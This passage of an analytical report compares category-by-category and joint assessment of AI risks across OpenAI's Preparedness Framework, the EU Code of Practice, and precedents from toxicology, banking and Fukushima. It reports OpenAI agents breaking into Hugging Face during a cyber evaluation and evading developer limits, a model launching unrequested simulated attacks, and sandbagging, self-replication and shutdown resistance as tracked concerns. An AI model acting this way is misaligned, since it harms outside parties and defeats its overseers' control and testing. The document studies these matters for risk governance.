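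The chapter describes how AI could increase three of the other five risks. It could make nuclear war more likely if a system wrongly reported an incoming strike, or if a government believed that AI would let it destroy an enemy's weapons before they could be used. It could make a deliberate pandemic more likely by spreading knowledge, although attackers would still need the equipment and skill to use it. It could worsen environmental damage if, for example, a system designed to maximise crop production ignored the value of forests. AI could also reduce these risks, such as by helping scientists develop vaccines. For asteroids, the team mentions only benefits, such as better detection, and for supervolcanoes it offers little beyond a general hope that AI will improve the monitoring and management of every hazard.

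The team describes these effects without estimating their size. It calls the risk from AI "deeply uncertain", meaning experts don't know, or can't agree on, how to model it or what probabilities to use. It found too little evidence to conclude that AI's effects on the other hazards would lead to a global catastrophe in the period it considered. The team wrote this in 2024, so its judgement doesn't account for the much more capable systems released since.

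Readers could still miscount the effects of AI. In its summary of trends over the next decade, the team attributes the rising risk of nuclear war to the spread of nuclear weapons and growing potential for conflict between states, but not to AI, even though the AI chapter explains how AI could contribute. A planner who read only the entry on nuclear war might leave out AI's contribution, and one who added the figures for AI and nuclear war together might count an AI-triggered war twice.

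The available figures are too vague to correct for this. The team cites a 2022 survey in which the median machine learning researcher gave a 5% chance that advanced AI would have an extremely bad long-run effect, such as human extinction. Some respondents may have had an AI-triggered nuclear war in mind. The team also reports estimates of the chance of nuclear war this century, ranging from negligible to more than 80%. These figures don't show how much of the 5% would also be counted in an estimate of nuclear risk.

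The section on interactions between the six hazards takes up less than a page of the final chapter and mentions about nine of the 15 possible pairs. For example, a pandemic could increase the risk of war, climate change could spread disease to new regions, and a very large comet impact could trigger a volcanic eruption. The section gives no probabilities or indication of which links matter most.

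By contrast, the AI chapter has about three pages on nuclear war, pandemics and environmental damage alone. AI's interactions received more attention partly because the chapter's writers treated them as part of their subject from the start. An organisation that keeps its assessments separate could likewise ask each team how its channel affects the others.

Even without numbers, the team could advise governments to build a portfolio of measures and to favour those that help against several hazards, such as stronger public institutions and civil defence. An asteroid-deflection system, by contrast, would be of little use against anything else. A qualitative map of interactions is enough to identify measures with wide benefits, but a government choosing whether to spend a billion dollars on civil defence or on AI safety would need to know how large those interactions are.

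## How AI developers and EU rules assess risks category by category

RAND was giving general advice, so it could leave open how large these interactions are. An AI developer has to decide whether a specific model is safe enough to train further, use or sell, usually under rules that deal with one category of risk at a time. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 and the European Union's code of practice for advanced AI models both work this way, although each has some provisions that span categories.

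### OpenAI's tracked categories

The framework covers only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI tests its models in three "Tracked Categories" of capability that could lead to such harm: biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning the ability to speed up AI research, including work on the system itself.

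OpenAI tracks a capability if it creates a risk that meets five criteria:

- plausible: OpenAI can identify a causal path from the capability to severe harm
- measurable: OpenAI has or can build tests that closely follow the potential for that harm
- severe: at least one plausible threat model ends in severe harm
- net new: nobody could cause the harm in that way, on that scale or at that cost with the tools of 2021
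- instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or no feasible measure can prevent it once the outcome has occurred

These criteria allow a biology team to describe a path that begins with a cyberattack. But the second criterion favours risks within a single category, because a test of biological or cyber capability is much easier to build than a test of how the two combine. The last criterion tends to exclude the slow damage that Kasirzadeh describes, because people could repair it for much of the time it was building up.

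OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework in April 2025, explaining that it doesn't fit the criteria and that many of the problems need solutions across society. This may be right for persuasion alone, but false information could obstruct the response to a pandemic, so a more persuasive model might make a biological catastrophe worse without causing severe harm by itself. An assessor who judges severity one category at a time will leave out such a capability.

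When a model reaches the High threshold in a category, OpenAI requires the safeguards for that category:

| Tracked Category | What a model at High can do | Safeguards required at High |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Help a novice create a known threat | Security controls, and protection against misuse before external release |
| Cybersecurity | Automate attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of software flaws | The same, plus protection against a misaligned model before large-scale internal use |
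| AI self-improvement | Help as much as a highly capable mid-career engineer assisting every OpenAI researcher | Security controls |

For all three categories, the main rule at the Critical threshold is that OpenAI halts further development until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls.

A model that reaches High in both biology and cybersecurity has to meet both sets of requirements, but OpenAI adds no requirements for the combination. A model just below High in each doesn't have to meet either set, even if the two capabilities would be dangerous together, as in the earlier example of a two-step harm.

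### OpenAI's research categories

OpenAI studies five more capabilities that don't meet its criteria but could still cause or contribute to severe harm. One of these Research Categories covers nuclear and radiological weapons. The other four concern what a model does by itself:

- long-range autonomy: carrying out a long series of actions, such as a whole cyberattack, without a person directing it
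- sandbagging: performing differently in safety tests from how it performs in real use
- autonomous replication and adaptation: surviving, copying itself, resisting shutdown and gaining resources
- undermining safeguards: deceiving the people or systems that oversee it, or sabotaging its own controls

Much of what OpenAI has written about interactions is in this list. OpenAI says some of these capabilities may cause no direct harm but could weaken the safeguards it relies on elsewhere, so its planned responses depend on results in other categories. For example, if a model is High or Critical in any Tracked Category, OpenAI proposes responding to long-range autonomy by requiring a report on safeguards against misalignment. For sandbagging, which could distort the results in every category, it proposes either testing in a way that overcomes the sandbagging or assuming a cautious upper limit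 on what the model can do.

Autonomous replication has a narrower definition, covering only a model that causes severe harm "without also utilizing capabilities tracked in other Tracked Categories". This prevents double counting but excludes some of the most natural examples. A model that broke into other people's computers to run copies of itself would be using a cyber capability, so it would not meet the definition. OpenAI would have to assess it under the cybersecurity category, with long-range autonomy as an aggravating factor.

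OpenAI's threat model for self-improvement also refers to risks beyond its own category. A model is Critical if, for several months, it lets OpenAI produce each new generation of models in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, or about four weeks in OpenAI's example. OpenAI warns that new capabilities and risks might then emerge faster than its oversight could handle. OpenAI has thus set a measurable threshold for an interaction in which one risk channel speeds up the others, but it has not set one for combinations of biological and cyber risks.

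### How OpenAI reaches a decision

Before a release, OpenAI runs automated tests, having decided in advance which scores indicate that a model may have reached a threshold. It puts the results in a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, which can ask for more evidence, such as expert attempts to draw out dangerous behaviour or a laboratory study. If the model has reached a threshold, staff write a Safeguards Report that lists the ways the harm could happen, matches safeguards to each, and assesses the remaining risk. The group makes a recommendation, and the chief executive or a deputy decides. A board committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

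The same few people therefore see the results from every category and make one decision about the whole model. They could easily discuss interactions between categories, but the framework doesn't require it. They have to judge whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk associated with each threshold. There is no combined rating or limit on total risk, so in effect a model passes if it passes in every category.

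If a competitor releases a dangerous model without similar safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own, but only after judging that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It gives no method for making that judgement, which would be difficult without some view of how risks in different categories combine.

OpenAI says that its two reports parallel those in Anthropic's rules and that it drew partly on Meta's framework for the five criteria.

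### The four risks in the EU Code

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, which can pose what the law calls systemic risks. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, sets out how developers can meet those duties. Developers who sign the Code can use it to show that they comply, though following it isn't conclusive proof.

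Every signatory to the Code must assess four specified risks: CBRN weapons and accidents, loss of control, cyber offence, and harmful manipulation. OpenAI left manipulation out of its own framework. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

The full assessment has four steps. The developer identifies the risks and writes scenarios for each one. It then analyses each risk by gathering background information, testing the model, modelling how the harm could occur, and estimating its probability and severity. Next it decides whether the risks are acceptable. If they aren't, it adds safeguards and returns to the first step.

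A developer must complete this process before it places a model on the European market. It may go ahead only if it finds the risks acceptable, and otherwise it may have to restrict, withhold or withdraw the model. It must also give the EU's AI Office a report that justifies the decision and describes the foreseeable conditions in which that justification would no longer hold. Those conditions could include a change in another risk channel. For example, a developer could write that its biological risk assessment assumes nobody has stolen the model's weights.

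### Whether the Code requires developers to model interactions

None of the Code's ten commitments expressly tells developers to model how one risk affects another. The closest provision is in an appendix, where Samwald and colleagues list six characteristics that can contribute to a risk being systemic. One is "compounding or cascading", which means the risk can trigger other systemic risks or a chain reaction.

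Developers use these characteristics mainly to decide which risks to add to the four that the Code specifies. Those four are included automatically, so a developer can identify them without asking whether they compound. Under the text of the Code, a developer might therefore consider whether a risk to economic security could set off a cyber crisis without ever considering whether a cyberattack could worsen a biological crisis.

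The Code arguably imposes this duty indirectly. Developers must use risk modelling methods that are at least state of the art, and they must take account of what they learned while identifying the risks. They must also interpret every commitment in light of the Code's purpose of assessing and reducing systemic risk. If a developer knows that one risk can trigger another, a model that ignores the link would be hard to defend. This reading seems reasonable, but a regulator would have to establish it case by case, because the Code refers to modelling "the systemic risk", in the singular.

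A similar gap could arise when a developer relies on an older model's assessment. The developer can treat a new model as "similarly safe" for a particular risk if it scores no higher on the relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible or immaterial differences. This also requires that the developer foresees no materially different scenario for that risk and knows of no other difference that would materially increase it. The developer is then exempt from some duties, including giving outside evaluators access after release to study that risk.

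A new model that matches its predecessor in biology but is much better at cyberattacks would meet the benchmark condition for biological risk. The other two conditions should still catch cases where the new cyber skills help someone get what they need for a biological attack, but only if the biology reviewer has thought about cyberattacks.

### The Code's test for overall risk

The Code is much clearer about the final judgement. Developers must explain and justify how they will determine whether each risk "and the overall systemic risk" are acceptable, so a signatory can't comply by publishing only four separate verdicts.

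However, the glossary doesn't define overall systemic risk, and the Code gives no rule for calculating it. The developer divides each specified risk into tiers based mainly on what the model can do. Tiers for different risks can't be added together, so a model in the second cyber tier and the first biological tier isn't in the third tier overall. The developer must also estimate each risk's probability and severity, but it may use labels instead of numbers, and four risks rated "moderate" could be moderate overall or much worse.

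Even numerical limits on each risk wouldn't show whether the overall risk is acceptable. Suppose a developer sets a limit of 2% for each of the four risks and estimates each at 1.9%. The chance of at least one harm is 7.6% if no two can happen together, but 1.9% if one event would cause all four. To judge the overall risk, the developer would also have to consider which case is closer to the truth and decide what total it would accept.

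The Code's required safety margin could cover part of the difference, because it must allow for limitations in the assessment, and leaving out interactions is one of them. But the developer would still need a rough idea of how large the interactions are to choose the margin.

The Code comes close to a separate-first order, because the developer analyses each risk and then judges the overall risk. The developer can't sell the model until it has made that judgement, which addresses one of the main objections to this order, that a developer could release a model on the separate results and leave the rest for later. The developer could still reduce the overall judgement to a sentence saying that every risk passed.

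### How OpenAI applies the Code

In May 2026 OpenAI published a summary of how it meets the Code and a similar Californian law. It said the *Preparedness Framework* is still the foundation for how it manages the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026), so the company now has two sets of published rules for overlapping dangers.

OpenAI's newer *Frontier Governance Framework* uses the Code's four categories and sets a much lower bar for harm than the *Preparedness Framework*. It includes the risk that a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of property damage in a single incident. It also treats self-improvement as part of loss of control, whereas the *Preparedness Framework* makes self-improvement a separate category. A link between self-improvement and loss of control is therefore an interaction between categories under the *Preparedness Framework* but a path within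 a single category under the newer framework.

OpenAI describes three tiers each for cyber offence, CBRN and loss of control. The upper two tiers for cyber and CBRN closely match the High and Critical thresholds. Most of the loss-of-control tiers are still exploratory. OpenAI sets out no tiers for manipulation, explaining that monitoring after release may work better than testing before it.

This is difficult to reconcile with the Code, which allows developers to use criteria other than tiers only for risks outside the four it specifies. OpenAI has a point that an influence operation depends heavily on how people use a model, which tests before release can't fully measure. But without tiers or an estimate for manipulation, OpenAI has little basis for including that risk in an overall judgement.

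OpenAI says it decides whether to accept the remaining risk by reviewing the tiers "for each systemic risk category" and adding safety margins. It is cautious within each category, and has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule out that they had. Its public summary includes no test for the four risks together. The full framework, which the AI Office receives, may include one, but the public can't tell from the summary how OpenAI meets the Code's requirement on overall risk.

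### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cyber evaluation broke into Hugging Face.

Under the *Preparedness Framework*, the skill they used belongs to cybersecurity. Using it without a person's direction belongs to long-range autonomy, and getting past the developer's limits probably belongs to undermining safeguards. One incident therefore involved a Tracked Category and one or two Research Categories. Under the EU Code, the incident falls between cyber offence and loss of control.

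Neither of the Code's categories is enough alone. Samwald and colleagues describe cyber offence largely in terms of people, such as malicious actors who can attack more easily. The agents at Hugging Face were being tested, not working for a customer who wanted to harm the company, so an estimate of how much a model helps criminals would not have covered this event. An assessment of whether a model tends to exceed its instructions would have come closer, but it would also have needed to consider whether the model was skilled enough for that tendency to affect anyone outside OpenAI.

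OpenAI's definition of loss of control includes evading the controls of a developer or user, which fits the incident. It also includes conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. Breaking into a computer system isn't on that list unless the intruder also takes something, so a reviewer who looked only at those crimes might have classified the event as purely a cyber matter.

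OpenAI had foreseen this combination in general terms. Its cyber threat model already covered a skilled model that could act alone and get around the company's controls, which is also why the table requires protection against a misaligned model for cybersecurity. But that requirement applies to large-scale internal use, and the break-in happened during an evaluation. For a High model still in development, the framework generally required security controls, with the other safeguards to be added before deployment. The incident therefore fell into a gap between stages of development as well as between risk categories.

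It also suggests a problem with the order of assessment. A developer tests a model's cyber capability partly to find out which safeguards the model needs. If the model can act by itself, the test may be dangerous before the developer knows which safeguards to use. The cyber team then needs advice from the loss-of-control team before the test, not after both teams have finished their reports.

The Code's rules on reporting incidents handle such cases better than its risk categories do. A developer has five days to make an initial report after learning that its model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach, and two days if the model caused a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The report must describe the chain of events and, once known, the root cause. The deadlines depend on the harm, so the developer can report the event before settling whether it was a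 cyber incident or a loss of control.

### Testing ability and conduct together

Capability tests usually measure whether a model succeeds at a task it was told to attempt, while conduct tests measure whether it does something it shouldn't. In September 2026, according to The Next Web, AISI reported a result that combined the two. With OpenAI's cyber filters switched off, a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra completed an unrequested simulated attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

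A run counted towards these figures only if the model attempted the attack and succeeded. Each percentage is therefore the share of runs with an attempt, multiplied by the share of attempts that succeeded. Astra's result is about 4.6 times Sol's, but the two percentages don't show how much of the increase came from ability and how much from conduct.

Suppose, with invented figures, that Astra attempted an attack in 30% of runs and succeeded in about 97% of those attempts. Sol's 6.3% overall success rate could then mean that it attempted attacks just as often but succeeded only 21% of the time, or that it succeeded just as reliably but attempted an attack in only 6.5% of runs.

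In the first case, Astra is more capable but no more inclined to attack, and an ordinary cyber test would detect the change. In the second, it is equally capable but more inclined to attack, and a cyber test would show no difference because both models are told to attack. Counting only attempts would detect the change just in the second case. The combined test detects an increase from either source, so it is more useful for comparing how dangerous two models are.

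A combined measure is less useful for choosing a remedy. A developer might respond to greater ability by restricting what the model can access, and to worse conduct by changing how it trains the model. To choose between these, the developer would need to know how many runs contained an attempt. Testers can record this during the same runs, so they can use both combined and separate measures.

The 29.2% and 6.3% figures come from simulated attacks, some of which might have been stopped by the filters that AISI switched off, so neither is the probability of a real attack. The result does show that testers can measure at least one interaction directly, without first finishing separate assessments of cyber skill and loss of control. This was possible because one model supplied both in a single run. Testing whether a cyberattack makes an outbreak worse would be much harder, because that depends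 on hospitals and governments.

### What OpenAI changed afterwards

OpenAI announced on 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold. On 18 August it connected this finding with the Hugging Face incident. It wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it needed a broader approach, "one that builds on and extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". It had already paused some training for two weeks and was still holding back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions.

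This statement described OpenAI's plan to revise the framework so that monitoring, alignment and security would work together throughout training and deployment. The change would close the gap between stages that the incident exposed. However, combining safeguards is different from assessing the risk categories together, and it would not necessarily produce an estimate of the combined risk.

In April 2025, OpenAI expected to update the framework, which sets its rules on capability, before any of its models reached Critical. OpenAI placed Astra at that level on 1 September 2026 and announced stronger safeguards for it, but does not appear to have published a revised framework by early December. It did revise its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that the October version puts faithfulness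 to human intent first among five values, and that current models don't yet fully reflect it.

The category ratings also remained in use. On 5 November, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, OpenAI released a specialised model for finding security flaws to a small group of vetted customers. A single rating may be a fair guide to most of the risk from a model with such a narrow purpose and so few users, but it is a poorer guide for a general-purpose model with millions of users.

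OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September, also proposed a different kind of assessment, in which developers write structured safety documents before continuing any advanced reinforcement learning run. Ideally, these would become safety cases, which are detailed, evidence-backed arguments about the risk of an activity. OpenAI was still working on a framework for them and called full safety cases an aspiration.

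Anyone writing a safety case has to defend a conclusion about a whole training run. If a cyber skill could help a model escape human control, the argument fails unless it addresses that possibility, whichever category it belongs to. Writers therefore have more reason to consider interactions than if they were filling in a form with a separate box for each risk. They can still overlook an interaction, though, and OpenAI acknowledges that AI safety cases will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

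By November, OpenAI required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and another before external release. It also reported holding back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, to allow more time to meet its safety standards. Reviews at each stage would address the timing problem at Hugging Face more directly than a new risk category would.

OpenAI's leaders have since proposed thresholds based on general capability instead of risk categories. According to a Greek news report, InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want developers to agree on shared limits and to show that they have adequate safeguards before their models pass each one. Altman and Brockman would base the limits on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, and on other tests. Lower perplexity is better. A model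 that gives each correct next word a 25% chance has a perplexity of 4, and one that gives it a 50% chance has a perplexity of 2.

Unlike separate thresholds, a general limit could prompt a review of a model that is just below the threshold in several categories. But it couldn't show which harms had become more likely or whether they would make each other worse. For example, two models with the same perplexity could differ greatly in cyber skill if one had more cyber training.

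The measure also has practical weaknesses. InfoCom, citing TechCrunch, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that labs would struggle to compare their figures and that perplexity misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders can't check the values OpenAI has published, because they come from the company's internal code. A developer could cross a general limit late, or dispute that it had crossed it at all, so regulators would still need the results of the separate cyber and biology tests.

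## What chemical safety, banking and nuclear safety found when they combined separate assessments

Toxicologists traditionally tested chemicals one at a time, banks measured their main financial risks separately, and nuclear engineers studied each reactor as if neighbouring reactors were safe. When researchers in all three fields later assessed the hazards together, they found cases in which the separate results had greatly understated the risk.

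### Eight chemicals with no detectable effect

Toxicologists usually test a chemical at several concentrations to find the highest one at which they detect no effect, called the no-observed-effect concentration (NOEC). The chemical may still have an effect at that concentration that is too small for the experiment to detect.

Silva, Rajapakse and Kortenkamp (2002), in *Something from "nothing"*, asked whether eight chemicals could have a combined effect when each was below this level. All eight weakly imitate the hormone oestrogen. They included bisphenol A, which is used in plastics, and genistein, which occurs in soya. The researchers tested the mixture on yeast cells engineered to respond to oestrogen, choosing the amounts according to each chemical's potency so that none would dominate. They kept every chemical below its NOEC or below the concentration that gives 1% of the maximum effect.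 The mixture still had a substantial effect.

The researchers also compared several ways of predicting that effect from results for the single chemicals. One of them, concentration addition, treats the chemicals as stronger and weaker versions of the same substance. The toxicologist divides each chemical's concentration, c, by the concentration that would produce a chosen effect on its own, EC. If the fractions add up to 1, the mixture should produce that effect:

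c₁/EC₁ + c₂/EC₂ + … + c₈/EC₈ = 1

Independent action instead assumes that the chemicals work in unrelated ways. If E is the effect of each chemical alone, as a share of the maximum, the predicted effect of the mixture is:

1 − (1 − E₁)(1 − E₂) … (1 − E₈)

An invented example shows how far apart the two predictions can be. Suppose all eight chemicals have the effect x²/(1 + x²), where x is the concentration divided by the concentration that gives half the maximum effect. At x = 0.1, each chemical alone has an effect of about 1%. Independent action predicts about 8% for the mixture, as does adding the eight effects. Concentration addition treats the mixture as one chemical at x = 0.8 and predicts 39%. The predictions differ because the effect rises faster than the concentration at low concentrations, so eight times the concentration has about 39 times the effect.

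Silva and colleagues found that concentration addition predicted the mixture's measured effect very closely, while independent action and adding the effects both clearly underestimated it. Someone who had tested each chemical carefully could therefore still have badly underestimated the mixture's effect by choosing the wrong rule for combining the results.

People had also dismissed these chemicals because the body's own oestrogen is so much stronger. Rajapakse, Silva and Kortenkamp (2002) tested that argument in *Combining Xenoestrogens at Levels below Individual No-Observed-Effect Concentrations* by adding a mixture of the weak chemicals to the natural hormone. The mixture greatly increased the hormone's effect. Developers use a similar argument when they say that a model adds little to what other AI systems already offer, but several models that each add little can add a lot together.

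The result in yeast also held in live fish. *Accurate Prediction of the Response of Freshwater Fish to a Mixture* describes an experiment in which each chemical was at a concentration too low to have an effect alone, but the mixture had an effect of more than 50%.

### How often chemicals exceed the prediction

None of this requires synergy, which in toxicology means a larger effect than the chosen rule predicts. People who favour assessing risks separately first would hope that synergy is rare, because toxicologists could then test chemicals one at a time and calculate the effects of mixtures. If it were common, results for single chemicals would be a poor guide to mixtures under any rule, and toxicologists would have to test the mixtures themselves.

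For chemicals that disrupt hormones in the same way, synergy seems uncommon. In 1996 researchers reported very strong synergy between pairs of oestrogenic pesticides, but they withdrew the results after problems reproducing them. Kortenkamp, in *Ten Years of Mixing Cocktails*, reviewed the next decade of research and found good evidence that adding doses (concentration addition) predicts the combined effect of chemicals in the same category, such as those that imitate oestrogen or those that block male hormones. An animal study of the pesticides vinclozolin and procymidone, published by the Danish Environmental Protection Agency, found no departure from additivity in organ weights, hormone levels or gene activity. Evans, Scholze and Kortenkamp (2012), in *Additive Mixture Effects of Estrogenic Chemicals in Human Cell-Based Assays*, tested mixtures of up to 17 chemicals because some earlier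 studies had found small deviations from concentration addition.

These results cover chemicals that act in similar ways, so they don't give a rate of synergy for chemicals in general. Mixtures of chemicals with different actions can behave quite differently. *Concentration Addition, Independent Action and Generalized Concentration Addition Models* reports that, in human cells, one fungicide raised the hormone progesterone to as much as 2,200% of its normal level, a breakdown product of DDT cut it to 18%, and ten other chemicals had no effect. A mixture of all twelve raised it to at most 770%. This was probably partly because the fungicide made up only a fraction of the mixture, but the DDT breakdown product was also acting in the opposite direction.

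### The hazard index

Regulators need a quicker method than fitting a curve for every chemical. A common one is the hazard index. To calculate it, they divide each exposure by its reference level, which is the level they consider acceptable for that chemical alone, and add the results. A total above 1 is a reason to look more closely. If a person's exposure to each of eight chemicals is 0.3 of its reference level, each exposure is acceptable on its own, but the index is 8 × 0.3 = 2.4.

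The index doesn't measure the chance or size of harm. A value of 2.4 doesn't mean that 2.4 times as many people will fall ill, partly because reference levels usually include safety margins. The index also assumes that the chemicals contribute to the same kind of harm. If four of the eight damage the liver and the other four affect hormones, the assessor should calculate a separate index for each group, which gives 1.2 for each.

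Practice has changed slowly. Seventeen years after the yeast experiment, *Analysis of individual and combined estrogenic effects of bisphenol, nonylphenol and diethylstilbestrol* (Mao, Song and colleagues, 2019) still described traditional toxicology as focused on individual compounds. It warned that limits for single chemicals may not protect people from combinations.

An AI developer could add scores the way the hazard index does. A model at 0.8 of the High threshold in both biology and cybersecurity would score 1.6, which might prompt a review that neither result would trigger alone. But toxicologists add such fractions because they have evidence that the chemicals act like doses of one another. Biological and cyber skills don't act this way, and their effects multiply when each supplies a step of the same attack. The combined AI score would therefore be useful at most as a reason to investigate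 further.

Chemical mixtures are a closer parallel to Kasirzadeh's accumulating disruptions, which do add up. An assessor who knows only that each chemical or disruption passed its own assessment can't calculate the total effect. Toxicologists can predict a mixture's effect because they keep the full dose-response curve for each chemical. AI teams would similarly have to share their measurements as well as their pass-or-fail results.

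### Market risk and credit risk

Banks have long distinguished between market risk (the risk that prices, interest rates or exchange rates will move against them) and credit risk (the risk that borrowers won't repay). International rules required a bank to calculate the capital it needed for each and add the two amounts. Many people considered this cautious, because the worst market and credit losses would rarely occur together.

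The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for banks, published a working group's results in *Findings on the interaction of market and credit risk* (2009). According to a Japanese summary from the Financial Services Agency (2009), people in the markets had expected large benefits from measuring the two risks together, because one would often offset the other. The financial crisis then showed that the risks could also make each other worse.

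Breuer, Jandačka and colleagues (2008), in *Regulatory capital for market and credit risk interaction*, had already found the flaw in the usual argument. Adding the two amounts is safe if the bank can split its holdings into one group exposed only to market risk and another exposed only to credit risk. The value of the whole portfolio, v, must then have the form

v(a, e) = v₁(a) + v₂(e)

where a stands for everything that affects borrowers' ability to pay and e for market conditions. If one loan depends on both at once, no such split exists, and the sum may be too low.

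Foreign-currency loans are a good example. Suppose an Austrian borrows Swiss francs worth €100 and can repay up to €120. The bank has borrowed the francs it lends him. If the franc rises by 15%, he owes €115 and can still pay. If instead his finances worsen until he can repay only €105, he can still pay the original €100. But if both happen, he owes €115 and can pay only €105, so the bank loses €10. An analyst who changed one condition at a time would have found no loss.

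Breuer and colleagues then simulated 100 hypothetical one-year loans of €10,000 each, in Swiss francs, to Austrian borrowers who could initially repay 1.2 times what they owed. They drew 100,000 possible combinations of economic growth, interest rates and exchange rates from a model fitted to past data. For borrowers with a 2% chance of default, the capital needed to cover unexpected losses was as follows:

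| Outcomes covered | Market risk alone | Credit risk alone | Sum | Both together | Both ÷ sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the worst 10% | €1,102 | €795 | €1,897 | €2,711 | 1.4 |
| Average of the worst 1% | €1,641 | €1,523 | €3,164 | €11,201 | 3.5 |
| Average of the worst 0.1% | €2,032 | €2,257 | €4,289 | €32,568 | 7.6 |

The error grows from modest in moderately bad years to very large in the worst ones. This is a concern for anyone assessing catastrophes, because they care most about the rarest and most harmful outcomes. For safer borrowers, with a 0.1% chance of default, the ratio ranged from 1.1 to 8.2.

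The ratio also rises sharply as borrowers' spare capacity to repay shrinks. In the worst 1% of outcomes, it was 1.8 for borrowers who could initially repay €13,000 on a €10,000 loan, 3.5 for those who could repay €12,000, and 19.5 for those who could repay only €11,000.

The error arose even though the two kinds of trouble had no common cause. Breuer and colleagues drew each borrower's personal misfortunes, such as losing a job, independently of the state of the economy. The risks interacted because of the loan contract, which allows a rise in the franc to use up the margin the borrower would need in a personal crisis. A cyberattack and an outbreak can likewise make each other worse even if they are statistically independent.

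Adding separate risk figures can also overstate the total risk. Hartmann, Kwast and Praet (2009), in *Towards the integrated measurement and management of market and credit risk*, describe research by Alessandri and Drehmann on UK banking. When interest rates rise, more borrowers default, and banks' margins shrink at first because their borrowing costs rise faster than the rates they charge. Banks later charge more for loans and recover some of the loss, so over long periods the sum of the separate figures can be much higher than the true risk. In *Does adding up of economic capital for market- and credit risk* (2010), the later journal version of their study, Breuer and colleagues also conclude that assessing the risks separately can either overstate or understate the total.

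### What banks and their regulators changed

Hartmann and colleagues recommend measuring market and credit risk together for each loan or investment instead of combining totals for the whole bank. They cite bank supervisors' finding that the banks hit hardest in the crisis tended to have trouble integrating the two risks across their businesses. This is suggestive, but the better-integrated banks may also have been better managed in other ways.

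Banks' separate measures of market and credit risk were hard to combine. Banks typically measured market risk over periods from a day to two weeks and credit risk over about a year. The two measures also used different units, and the credit figures often left out income from loans that borrowers were repaying. AI assessors face the same mismatch when they combine results from cyber tests and laboratory trials.

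The Basel Committee kept the separate calculations but, in effect, added some credit risk to the one for market risk. Its *Revisions to the Basel II market risk framework*, issued in July 2009, required extra capital for the risk that issuers of bonds and similar assets held for trading would default or have their credit ratings cut. In October the Basel Committee (2009) estimated that its changes would increase the average capital requirement for trading by two to three times its level at the time, although the changes dealt with much more than this interaction. Market risk still has its own calculation in the committee's current rules, *Calculation of RWA for market risk* (2026). The same document covers losses on derivatives when the other party becomes less likely to pay, which is partly a credit risk and partly a market risk.

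The Basel rules also make banks responsible for holding enough capital beyond the minimum, and the Basel Committee expects supervisors to check how well banks judge the amount they need and to step in if they judge badly. The separate risk figures therefore determine only the minimum, whereas an AI developer that treats a pass in every category as permission to release a model is treating its separate assessments as sufficient.

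Breuer and colleagues proposed a simpler fix. Regulators could let banks keep separate calculations but require them to assume, when measuring market risk, that borrowers have little ability to pay. If the assumed ability to pay is low enough, adding the separate results overestimates the total risk, and banks have a reason to build a combined model because it would let them hold less capital. AI assessors could similarly require the biology team to assume that someone has stolen the model and that hospitals are already under strain. A developer that found the resulting estimate too pessimistic would have to measure the interaction to justify a lower one.

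### Reactors studied one at a time

Nuclear engineers use probabilistic safety assessment, which Wisakanto and colleagues adapted for AI, to trace the chains of events that could damage a reactor's core and estimate how often each would occur. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Technical Approach to Probabilistic Safety Assessment for Multiple Reactor Units* (2019) reports that engineers had usually assessed each reactor alone, on the unstated assumption that everything else on the site was safe. Engineers had also tended to put earthquakes, fires and floods in separate models, and nearly all existing assessments left out tsunamis.

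Yet most sites (139 of 191) have more than one reactor, according to the IAEA's *Multi-unit Probabilistic Safety Assessment* (2023). Reactors on the same site usually share a connection to the electricity grid and a source of cooling water, and some share safety equipment.

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut off outside power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan. The reactors that were running shut down as designed, and the emergency generators started. The earthquake also caused a tsunami. The plant's design allowed for one 5.7 metres high, and the site stood 10 metres above the sea, but the water reached more than 14 metres. It flooded the turbine buildings, which housed generators and the switchgear that distributes power. Because the switchgear was damaged, workers couldn't restore the safety systems even after outside power supplies arrived. Three reactor cores suffered severe damage.

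Once several reactors were in trouble, each made the others harder to save. Hydrogen explosions at Unit 1 on 12 March and at Unit 3 two days later interfered with recovery work. Hydrogen from Unit 3 also flowed into the building of Unit 4, which had been shut for inspection, and exploded there. Cooling the spent fuel pools took people and equipment away from the damaged reactors, which in the IAEA's view probably made the core damage worse. Radioactive contamination then limited where people could work.

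The IAEA concludes that engineers could not have found these problems by studying one reactor at a time, and calls this probably the most profound lesson of the accident.

### The separate study that might have prevented the accident

The same review contains some of the best evidence for careful separate assessment. The IAEA argues that engineers would probably have found the badly placed electrical equipment through a sound study of flooding from burst pipes inside the plant, even without considering a tsunami. It estimates that such a study would have put the frequency of core damage at at least once in 1,000 reactor-years, which regulators generally consider unacceptable. If the company had then moved or protected the equipment, the tsunami might not have caused a meltdown.

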